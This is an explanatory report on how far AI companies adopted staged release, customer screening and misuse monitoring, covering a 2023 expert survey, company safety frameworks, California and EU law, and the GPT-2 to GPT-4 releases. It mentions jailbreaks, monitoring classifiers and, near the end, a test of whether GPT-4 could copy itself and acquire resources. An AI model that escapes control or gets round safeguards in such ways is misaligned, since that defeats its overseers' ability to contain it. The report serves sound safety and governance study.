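# Staged Release, Customer Screening and Misuse Monitoring: How Far AI Companies Adopted What Experts Endorsed in 2023

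## What did experts endorse in 2023?

Staged release, customer screening and misuse monitoring are ways for an AI company to control who uses a powerful model and what they do with it. In a staged release, the company first offers a new model to a few users, or for a few uses, and widens access as evidence of its safety grows. Customer screening means any check the company makes, before granting access, on who customers are and what they intend to do. The identity check is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking. In misuse monitoring, software and staff review how people use a model after its release. These practices matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

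These practices all depend on where the model runs. A company can keep a model on its own servers and give customers access through an application programming interface (API), which their software uses to send requests and receive answers. The customer never holds the model, so the company can turn an applicant away, keep a record of requests or close an account. A company can also publish the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone can then download, run and alter this open-weight model, and the developer sees none of it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a customer's own data, can change the model's behaviour, including its response to harmful requests. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and some companies also sell fine-tuning through their APIs.

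In the spring of 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, there was no settled view of which of these practices a responsible company should adopt. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of what specialists already supported. The seven researchers, who worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, saw rules as developing in four steps: companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write the standards into law. They meant the survey to help with the second step.

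### Who answered, and how

The researchers invited 92 people and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They had chosen sectors first, then organisations, then individuals, and had judged expertise by signs such as publications and job title. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Of the 33 who let the researchers print their names, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI, though OpenAI staff may be among the 18 who stayed anonymous. All respondents answered for themselves, not their employers.

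The questionnaire contained 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The researchers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. By AGI labs they meant companies with the stated goal of building it, and they also counted Microsoft and Meta. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". They did not have to give reasons. Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating.

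### How the access practices scored

The table lists the statements on access and monitoring alongside the one on pre-deployment risk assessment, which was the highest-rated of the fifty. The statements on KYC checks and post-deployment evaluations were optional, so fewer people answered them.

| Practice | What respondents rated, in paraphrase | Mean | Agree | Disagree | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
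| Pre-deployment risk assessment | Identify and evaluate a powerful model's risks before deploying it | 1.90 | 98% | 0% | 51 |
| Safety restrictions | Set limits after deployment, for instance on who can use the model and how | 1.80 | 98% | 0% | 51 |
| Monitoring of systems and their uses | Watch closely how people use deployed systems and how the systems affect society | 1.75 | 98% | 2% | 51 |
| Evaluations after deployment | Keep testing for dangerous capabilities as new information comes in | 1.73 | 97% | 3% | 37 |
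| KYC screening | Run KYC checks before people can use powerful models | 1.35 | 87% | 0% | 38 |
| Staged deployment | Start with few applications and users, and scale up as confidence in safety grows | 1.33 | 92% | 4% | 51 |
| No unsafe open-sourcing | Do not open-source a powerful model without showing that this is safe enough | 1.25 | 84% | 14% | 51 |
| API-only access | Strongly consider offering powerful models only through an API | 1.19 | 76% | 8% | 51 |

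The arithmetic behind a mean is simple, and the KYC statement is a good example because so few people were against it. Of the 38 who answered, none disagreed, four neither agreed nor disagreed, 16 somewhat agreed, 17 strongly agreed and one did not know. The researchers left "I don't know" out of the means, so 37 ratings remain:

(4 × 0 + 16 × 1 + 17 × 2) / 37 = 50 / 37 = 1.35

The share who agreed uses a different denominator, which includes the person who did not know, so it is 33 out of 38, or 87%. Including people who did not know makes a bigger difference for API-only access, where there were four. The 39 people who agreed were 76% of all 51 respondents, but 83% of the 47 who gave a rating.

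Thirteen respondents skipped the KYC statement. If all of them had answered "neither agree nor disagree", the mean would drop to 1.00 and the share agreeing would drop to 65%, which is still a majority but no longer a near-consensus.

Nearly every statement in the survey scored well, with an average of 1.39, and respondents on average agreed with 85% of the statements they saw. A practice's rank is therefore more informative than its raw score. Monitoring ranked sixth out of fifty and evaluations after deployment ninth. KYC checks, staged deployment, the limit on open-sourcing and API-only access ranked between 30th and 39th, and all four scored below the survey average. The order of these four means little because the standard errors, 0.11 to 0.15, are about as large as the gaps between the scores.

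More respondents strongly agreed with the statement on open-sourcing (57%) than with those on staged deployment (49%) or KYC checks (45%). But seven of the 51 disagreed with it, among the highest counts for any statement, which lowered its mean score. Some of them were presumably thinking of the benefits of letting outsiders study a model and build on it. Staged deployment, by contrast, had broad but fairly mild support, and two people strongly disagreed with it.

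KYC checks had much less support than the statement on safety restrictions. The researchers' examples of a restriction included limits on who can use a model, and a KYC check is one way to impose such a limit. But while 82% strongly agreed that companies should have appropriate restrictions, only 45% of those who answered strongly agreed that companies should run KYC checks. Support seems to have been lower when the wording was closer to an actual procedure.

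Schuett and colleagues read the lower scores differently, suspecting that the statements on deployment were too general because the right way to deploy a model depends on circumstances. Elsewhere in the paper, they suspected that general wording had raised agreement across the whole survey. General wording could have lowered agreement with some statements and raised it with others, but there is no way to tell without respondents' reasons.

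### Why monitoring missed the headlines

The paper's abstract names five practices that 98% of respondents supported: pre-deployment risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, safety restrictions and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm so that the company can fix the weakness. Monitoring also had 98% support but is not on the list. Each of the five had a mean score of at least 1.76. Red teaming reached that with 90 points from 51 people, and monitoring had 89, so one respondent answering one step higher would have closed the gap. *New Survey*, a summary for general readers by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, came out a month later. It put the same five practices in a heading and mentioned monitoring only in the text below.

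The researchers' recommendations to companies likewise singled out third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and better risk management. They may have seen less need to press for monitoring and know-your-customer (KYC) checks because, as far as they could establish, some companies had already started doing these. OpenAI listed KYC among its safety best practices, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described how they monitored the use of their models. The researchers found no public statement from Anthropic about monitoring but strongly suspected that it monitored use too. They found no public information on how far any company had got with evaluations after deployment.

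The survey gives some support to the idea that these practices drew less notice than testing did. Respondents supported know-your-customer (KYC) checks and staged release less strongly than testing. They supported monitoring no less strongly, and its low profile is due more to the cutoff the researchers chose.

### What nobody asked

None of the fifty statements was about enforcement, meaning what a company does to a user who breaks its rules, from a warning to a ban or a report to the police. A few were related. Respondents agreed that companies should have an emergency plan, which might include restricting access, but that statement was about a model going wrong, not a customer misusing it. They also agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other, and share intelligence about security threats. Respondents could agree with all of these statements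 without having a view on when a company should close an account or what evidence it should need.

Fine-tuning appeared in one survey statement, as an example of an update that a company makes to its own model. The statement was that companies should assess risk again after such an update (mean 1.14, with 14% against). The survey did not cover whether customers who want to fine-tune a model need closer checks than those who only send it questions.

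The researchers also invited respondents to name practices missing from the list, and received 50 suggestions. One respondent suggested that companies save logs of interactions with their systems, and another that they limit API access to applications they had vetted and approved, to prevent misuse. Both ideas go further than the original statements. Without logs, a company can catch misuse only as it happens, and vetting an application means asking what a customer is building as well as who the customer is. Each idea came from one person, so neither has an agreement score. None of the 50 suggestions concerned banning abusive users.

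The statements also left out details that determine how demanding each practice would be. They set no threshold for a "powerful" model, so a company could run KYC checks for its strongest model alone and claim to comply. They also gave no dates, and the researchers acknowledged that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now, and others as meaning once AGI is close. The statement on monitoring covered effects on society as well as individual use, so the 98% agreement does not show support for staff reading customers' conversations. How to monitor use while respecting privacy was one of the open questions at a workshop that the researchers held on 5 May 2023 with 21 of the people they had invited.

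### How much the agreement is worth

In 2025 The Unjournal, a project that commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of this survey. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the paper highly. Pacchiardi and Reinstein organised the evaluations and disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second. The evaluators' objections concerned the sample, the choice of statements and the meaning of the answers.

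The researchers used a purposive sample, choosing people for their knowledge rather than at random. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warned that safety-minded people were probably over-represented, which seems right. The survey is still good evidence of what specialists in AI safety and governance recommended in 2023, since 92 people were a large part of a small field, but it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Schuett and colleagues conceded that they had probably favoured people they already knew of, and that future surveys should include experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

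The second evaluator pointed out that the researchers had taken some of the statements from what companies were already doing or planning. Company staff, who made up about half of the sample, may therefore have been approving of their own companies' practices. They did agree more on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36), but this difference hardly appears in the statements on access. Company staff and academics gave KYC checks the same mean, 1.43, and company staff rated both staged deployment and monitoring slightly lower than academics did.

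Company staff gave lower ratings than the other groups to some statements that would restrict what companies can do. They rated API-only access 1.08, compared with 1.44 from academics and 1.50 from civil society. They rated pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear 1.36, compared with 1.91 from both other groups. Notifying a government before deployment received 0.55 from company staff, 1.45 from academics and 1.00 from civil society. The pattern is only suggestive, because no difference on any single statement was statistically significant and the two smaller groups had only about a dozen members each.

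The most damaging criticism, to my mind the one that any reader of the table should remember, is about price.

 

Respondents could agree with every practice without giving anything up. In *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, the first evaluator proposed testing whether people would still support red teaming and outside audits if these delayed a launch for a long time. The same test applies to staged release, which deliberately delays wider access, and to KYC checks, which some customers will refuse.

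Schuett and colleagues had anticipated part of this two years earlier. They granted that specific wording would probably have lowered agreement, but called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because, they argued, broad support shows which practices are worth making concrete. That is a fair defence of the survey as a starting point, but it leaves open whether support would last once the practices were made concrete. People at the workshop already saw reasons it might not, noting that companies might give up profit for safety only if their rivals did too, and that a company that identifies and discloses a risk may give evidence to people who sue it.

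In 2023, 92% of respondents agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors. The respondents may not have changed their minds, since they never spoke for their employers, but their agreement did not bind the companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues more generally that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers to adopt them.

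No published survey appears to have put the same fifty statements to experts again. Later surveys are larger but cover other topics. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) polled 166 experts in 2024 on the levels of risk or capability at which companies should act. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* polled 272 experts on which risks matter most and who is responsible for them. The organisers of the Unjournal evaluations pointed to one partly overlapping study, on measures against systemic risks from general-purpose models, but still called for a follow-up with a better sample and sharper questions. The scores for KYC checks and staged deployment therefore date from when GPT-4 was less than two months old.

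## Do safety frameworks and laws require these practices?

When the survey closed in May 2023, no leading AI company had published a safety framework, a policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and limits those risks. Anthropic published its first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. California and the European Union have since written such frameworks into their rules. If the practices the experts endorsed had become standard, these documents should include them.

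### What twelve frameworks have in common

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and first proposed policies of this kind, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine common elements:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | 12 |
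| Accountability | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger protection) | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The list of nine does not include staged release, customer screening or misuse monitoring. Two of the nine items are about testing, and a third, capability thresholds, depends on it. A reader who saw only this list would conclude that companies had followed the experts' advice on testing and ignored it on access.

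The access practices come under deployment mitigations, which METR defines as measures on access and on the model itself that prevent unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities. All twelve frameworks include some deployment mitigations, though not all include capability thresholds. But a company that only trains its model to refuse harmful requests would also count as having deployment mitigations, so the count of twelve is weak evidence that the frameworks include any particular practice.

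In the passages METR quotes under this heading and in OpenAI's own text, at least nine frameworks mention monitoring or filtering user requests and model answers, though the coding company Magic says only that it may do this. The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI mention some form of customer screening. Only Microsoft's and OpenAI's mention staged release. Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA address fine-tuning, Amazon by training its models to withstand malicious fine-tuning and NVIDIA by restricting unguarded fine-tuning in its customisation software. These counts are rough minimums because METR quotes only extracts. Its extract from OpenAI's framework includes none of the access practices, although an appendix to that framework lists them all.

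Anthropic's version 2.2, in force from May 2025, was the most demanding text of the twelve on these points. It applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before giving the public access to such a model, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria, and four of them concern access and use:

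- For monitoring, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was staying within the accepted range, and then review the system regularly.
- For rapid remediation, it had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) quickly enough to prevent catastrophic harm. Its examples included reports to the police and keeping logs.
- For trusted users, it had to set criteria for sharing a version with weaker safeguards, and make up for the weaker safeguards by other means, such as vetting, access controls and monitoring.
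- For third-party environments, it had to document how all this would hold when the model ran on a partner's platform.

Anthropic's trusted-user criterion was narrower than the KYC checks in the 2023 survey. It covered vetting for customers who wanted fewer safeguards than other customers had, and it did not require checks on ordinary subscribers.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, addressed similar measures in one sentence, listing monitoring, account moderation and user verification among those its safeguards "may include". Microsoft committed to using phased release "as appropriate" for models with novel or advanced capabilities, sharing a model first with defined groups of trusted users. Its stated purpose was to understand how the model performs in use, rather than to keep it from people who would misuse it.

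### What changed in 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2026. OpenAI kept its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* and added a second document for regulators. The table compares what the three companies' own frameworks contain.

| Practice | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
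| Staged release | Not named | Not a listed safeguard, but a small or private release may count as lower risk | Gradual release to wider groups of users |
| Customer screening | Access controls for trusted users | User verification | Identity checks and established customer relationships |
| Misuse monitoring | Classifiers and threat intelligence | Monitoring and analysis | Automated and human review of requests, answers and patterns of use |
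| Enforcement | Acting quickly on breaches of the usage policy, as a recommendation to the industry | Account moderation | Blocking, permanent bans and contact with the police |
| Strength of the wording | Will keep protections at least as strong, but details may change | "May include" | Illustrative examples |

Anthropic made the biggest change when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the seven criteria. It lists in one column what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and in another what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its existing protections. These include classifiers, which are smaller models that label requests and answers as harmful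 or harmless, and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those classifiers.

Anthropic kept the trusted-user arrangement but dropped the requirement to set criteria for it. It also dropped the criterion on partners' platforms, although the officer in charge of the policy still reviews major deployment contracts. Anthropic says that a specific list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and that it now prefers to define what kind of argument a developer should make about risk.

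According to Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the second version, from October 2024, had already replaced detailed safeguards with more general requirements. Alongside that version, Anthropic published an account of customer vetting, which it labelled non-binding, that was fuller than any version of the policy quoted here. It planned to judge each partner who needed adjusted safeguards on how trustworthy the partner was overall and how beneficial the intended use would be.

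Anthropic replaced advance detail with more reporting afterwards. It has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that describes its safeguards and how well they work. If its practice departs from that description, it must track the change and report it. Outsiders who want to know what vetting involves would learn more from a candid report than from the old criteria, which set a standard without showing whether Anthropic met it, but they would learn less from a vague one.

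The thresholds matter as much as the safeguards attached to them. Version 3.4 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks. Yet Mythos, the model that Anthropic restricted most conspicuously in the first half of 2026, had drawn alarm for its ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company can restrict a release even if its framework doesn't require it to, but without such a requirement it can also choose not to restrict the next one.

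Google DeepMind changed less in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which keeps the same list of optional safeguards and adds a lower tier of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. When a model reaches a lower-tier threshold for misuse, the company must now go through the process of choosing and assessing safeguards. The framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only at the higher tier. The first of the lower thresholds for misuse concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

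Google DeepMind's framework allows for staged release but does not commit the company to starting small. The company considers the scope of a deployment when it assesses the remaining risk, because a small private release may be much less dangerous than a public one. It may also skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the risk. That is sensible if the testers really are few and trustworthy.

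OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has by far the most detail, but it commits the company to little. For each plausible route by which malicious users could cause severe harm, OpenAI must support at least one of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model (robustness), that OpenAI will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale (usage monitoring), or that the people with access will not use the model to cause such harm (trust-based access). Identity checks and gradual release are examples of ways to support the third claim. If OpenAI is satisfied that its model reliably refuses to give dangerous help, it does not have to support the other two claims and can let anyone use the model.

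The same appendix includes unusually concrete examples of how to measure whether safeguards work. OpenAI could count how many accounts its testers can create undetected, time how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak, or test whether a banned user can return under a new identity. It presents these as illustrations and warns against treating the appendix as a definitive list for any launch.

The appendix also covers only what OpenAI calls High capability. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no models at the next level, Critical, and expected to update the framework before it did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The framework was therefore still in use that summer, but its appendix gave no examples for the level Astra might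 have reached.

### What independent graders found

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, has graded the same twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 judgments includes a score, supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement. Many of the criteria include practices that had broad support in the 2023 survey.

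Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, which sells models to businesses, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Risk treatment, the part closest to customer screening and monitoring, had a median of 21%. It also covers the security of model weights and evidence that a model is safe in itself, so the 21% does not measure the access practices alone.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, both overall and for risk treatment, if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This comparison is more useful than the raw scores because companies can hardly object that their own competitors' promises are impossible to make, whereas they could object that aviation had decades to develop its practices.

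The researchers graded whether the documents contained commitments, and warned that documents may not reflect what companies do. A score of 21% therefore does not mean that a company carries out a fifth of the necessary safeguards. They also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Google DeepMind's wording on user verification and Microsoft's wording on phased release both have this problem. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite, which removed several commitments that a grader could have checked.

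Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, judged each company against absolute standards and chose their own weights. The Institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D-, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The Institute advised the last four to publish a full framework.

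These grades are broader than SaferAI's scores and harder to trace to a particular commitment, since the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The index has 37 indicators, and six are about risk assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. None has staged release, customer screening or the monitoring of customers' use in its title, so a company that introduced identity checks for every customer would have no obvious indicator specifically for them. One indicator is about protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, and the access practices presumably also count under risk treatment, one of the four indicators for frameworks.

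The claim that these practices draw less attention than testing holds up fairly well here. METR's comparison covers them under a general heading, and an index that reviewers and journalists use to rank companies includes them without a separate indicator, so readers have to look for them in both.

### What the law requires

Neither California nor the EU requires staged release or customer screening for AI models in general. Between them, their laws require companies to publish a policy, follow whatever policy they have published, and keep risk below some level.

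California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also called the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. It has stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework. They can choose their own mitigations, but the framework must describe, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they apply the mitigations, and how they review them when deciding whether to deploy a model.

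California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). If a company wrote in its framework that it would verify the identity of every customer for its strongest model, and then gave customers access without a check, California could fine it. If the company had written only that its safeguards "may include" verification, the same conduct would probably not be a violation. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

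This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the binding document general, and the two companies with the best-graded frameworks have each separated that document from their main policy. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a governance framework for California and the EU, and in the announcement it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

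The safety mitigations section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to appropriate measures and lists several kinds of monitoring after launch: classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. It doesn't mention identity checks or gradual release, both of which OpenAI's voluntary framework includes as examples. The omission may be innocent, since a compliance document need only cover what the law covers. Still, California can enforce this document but probably not the voluntary framework, which covers access more fully.

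SB 53 also covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Ordinary fraud through a chatbot account falls well below these thresholds. Unless a company has promised in its own framework to look for such fraud, it could stop doing so without obviously breaching SB 53.

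The EU comes closer to requiring the practices themselves. Its AI Act sets safety duties for any company that trains a model with at least 10^25 operations and deploys it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A company can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined to sign and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement, a year after signatories were first expected to comply.

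Measure 5.1 of the Code requires signatories to adopt appropriate safety mitigations that hold up under attack, including attempts to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Signatories must also take account of how they release and distribute the model. The Code's examples include staged access, where a company might limit API access to vetted users, widen access gradually as post-release monitoring produces evidence, or hold back the weights at first. An official text therefore includes all three practices and, as the experts had in mind, bases wider access on monitoring.

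They appear there as examples, however, alongside other measures such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs or training it to refuse. The binding requirement, in Measure 4.2, is that a signatory go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. A company that relies on refusals and filters alone can comply if it can defend that judgment to the AI Office. The judgment would be harder to defend for a company that releases a dangerous model to everyone on the first day than for one that starts with vetted users, and the Code may influence behaviour most in this way.

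Monitoring has firmer support. Signatories commit to monitoring the models they have put on the market, and they must include any patterns they detect in their reports of serious incidents. Those reports are due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years. None of this requires them to read individual customers' conversations. A company could gather much of the information from complaints, outside researchers and the businesses that build on its model.

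New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not bind anyone. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's SB 53 but stricter, because developers will have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident and their frameworks will need more detail. The added detail could help outsiders if it covers how a company screens customers, but the company would still have chosen those measures itself.

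The strictest legal limits on access in 2026 came from export controls rather than safety laws. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the US Commerce Department used these controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. A government can therefore restrict a particular model quickly without any general rule on staged release or customer checks.

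### Five levels of adoption

A company that only reserves the right to verify its users has done less than one that verifies them, and one that also lets outsiders test its checks has done the most. A five-level scale based on public evidence distinguishes these companies, while counting them all as having adopted customer screening would hide most of the important differences.

| Adoption level | Evidence | Example |
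|---|---|---|
| Not stated | No public statement about the practice | Monitoring at Anthropic at the time of the 2023 survey |
| Stated in policy | The company has written that it will or may follow the practice | User verification, judged on Google DeepMind's framework alone |
| In operation | There is public evidence that the practice applies to actual users | The access controls for trusted users that Anthropic lists among its existing protections |
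| Results published | The company reports what the practice has produced, such as cases, counts or error rates | OpenAI's regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, which the Future of Life Institute credits as progress |
| Checked from outside | An independent party has examined whether the practice works | Outside testing of OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities, a testing practice rather than one of access |

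For each practice, a company gets the highest level that public evidence supports. A company may be doing more than it discloses, as Anthropic probably was in 2023, but outsiders cannot rely on a safeguard they know nothing about. Evidence for one practice does not count toward another. For example, a published number of banned accounts is evidence of enforcement, but it shows little about whether the company checked who those users were before giving them access.

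The levels measure the evidence for a practice, so its quality has to be judged separately. A company that publishes the results of its poor monitoring will rank above one that keeps its excellent monitoring secret. The second level also covers both firm promises and statements that a company "may" do something.

SB 53 mostly pushes companies from the first level to the second. Its duty to comply can push them to the third when their promises are specific enough to break. The frameworks and the two gradings are mainly evidence for the second level, because they concern what companies have written. To check customer screening itself, an independent tester might try to open accounts under false identities and publish how many attempts succeeded.

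## How does staged release work?

The gradual release that Microsoft and OpenAI describe in their frameworks is a cycle. After each step, the company watches what happens, fixes what it can and decides whether to widen access, wait or pull back. The early stages only delay the full launch if waiting and pulling back are not real options.

### What a company can stage

Most companies that describe their release stages start by limiting how many people, and which people, can use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that seven developers disclose the stages of a model's release. Google's description is the fullest it quotes. Google may test a model internally, then release it to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of its users. It may also release the model country by country and language by language.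 It requires extra testing before a product reaches people under 18.

Users are only one of the things a company can vary:

| What varies | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Selected testers | Anyone who signs up |
| Features | Text only | Text and images |
| Volume | Low limit on requests | Higher limit |
| Permitted uses | Narrow applications that the company has approved | Most lawful applications |
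| Safeguards | Refusal of a whole topic | Refusal of the harmful requests within it |
| Model size | Smallest version | Largest version |
| Openness | Research paper or API | Downloadable weights |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the model through a website or app), API, downloadable, and fully open, with all components public. Outsiders can study a more open model more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over it. Staged release is one level on this scale, but a company can also move a model along the scale in stages. For example, an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers first, then opening an API, and releasing the weights last.

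Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Staged release works only while the company can keep the unreleased parts secure.

Solaiman describes staged release as running over a predetermined period, with time between stages for monitoring and research. The statement in the 2023 survey instead tied each expansion to growing confidence in safety. The difference matters when a stage reveals problems or yields no new evidence about safety, because a company following a timetable could still move to the next stage.

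### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI carried out the first well-known staged release of a language model in 2019, with GPT-2. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It had trained four versions but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (learned numbers), in February. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

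*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of those nine months. Staff watched public forums for signs of misuse. Four research institutions studied the larger versions before their public release, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated hand-picked fake news stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy.

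OpenAI found some talk of misuse but little planning and no large-scale misuse. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to have little technical skill. These findings gave OpenAI some of the confidence it needed to publish the full model, but the evidence was limited. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged they could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe than forum users. Before November, the public had only smaller versions, so OpenAI learned about the full model's effects mostly from partners and its own tests.

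Meanwhile, a group of students published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that they could. OpenAI conceded that motivated people could replicate its results whether or not it released the model. The stages gave researchers and the public time to prepare, but OpenAI could not have recalled any version once people had downloaded it.

### From published models to controlled access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that model size was a very imprecise control, because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks. It proposed structured access instead, which lets people use a model without giving them the means to copy or alter it. The developer controls who uses the model, for what and how often, and prevents users from removing those controls by modifying the model. This works best when the model stays on the developer's servers.

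GPT-3 was Shevlane's main example. OpenAI opened an API to it in June 2020 as a private beta with a waiting list. It reviewed each application before it went live, considering how open-ended and risky the application was and who would use it. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: it needed revenue, the models were too large and expensive for most people to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse.

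The waiting list lasted 17 months, but the model was already widely used before it ended. After nine months, more than 300 applications were using the model, which generated 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). When OpenAI ended the list in November 2021, it said better safeguards had made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely (OpenAI, 2021).

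The beta showed OpenAI that it had prepared for too few kinds of misuse. It had designed its rules and detection systems around threats such as political disinformation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of people attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot with longer answers showed that the limit had little effect on violations. A release stage, unlike a laboratory test, could show that real users mostly did not pose the threat the limit was designed to stop.

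OpenAI did more of the safety work on GPT-4 before launch. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision, with more than 50 outside experts. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at this. But the group had no access to the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch's timing would affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that delaying it another six months would reduce the pressure to race.

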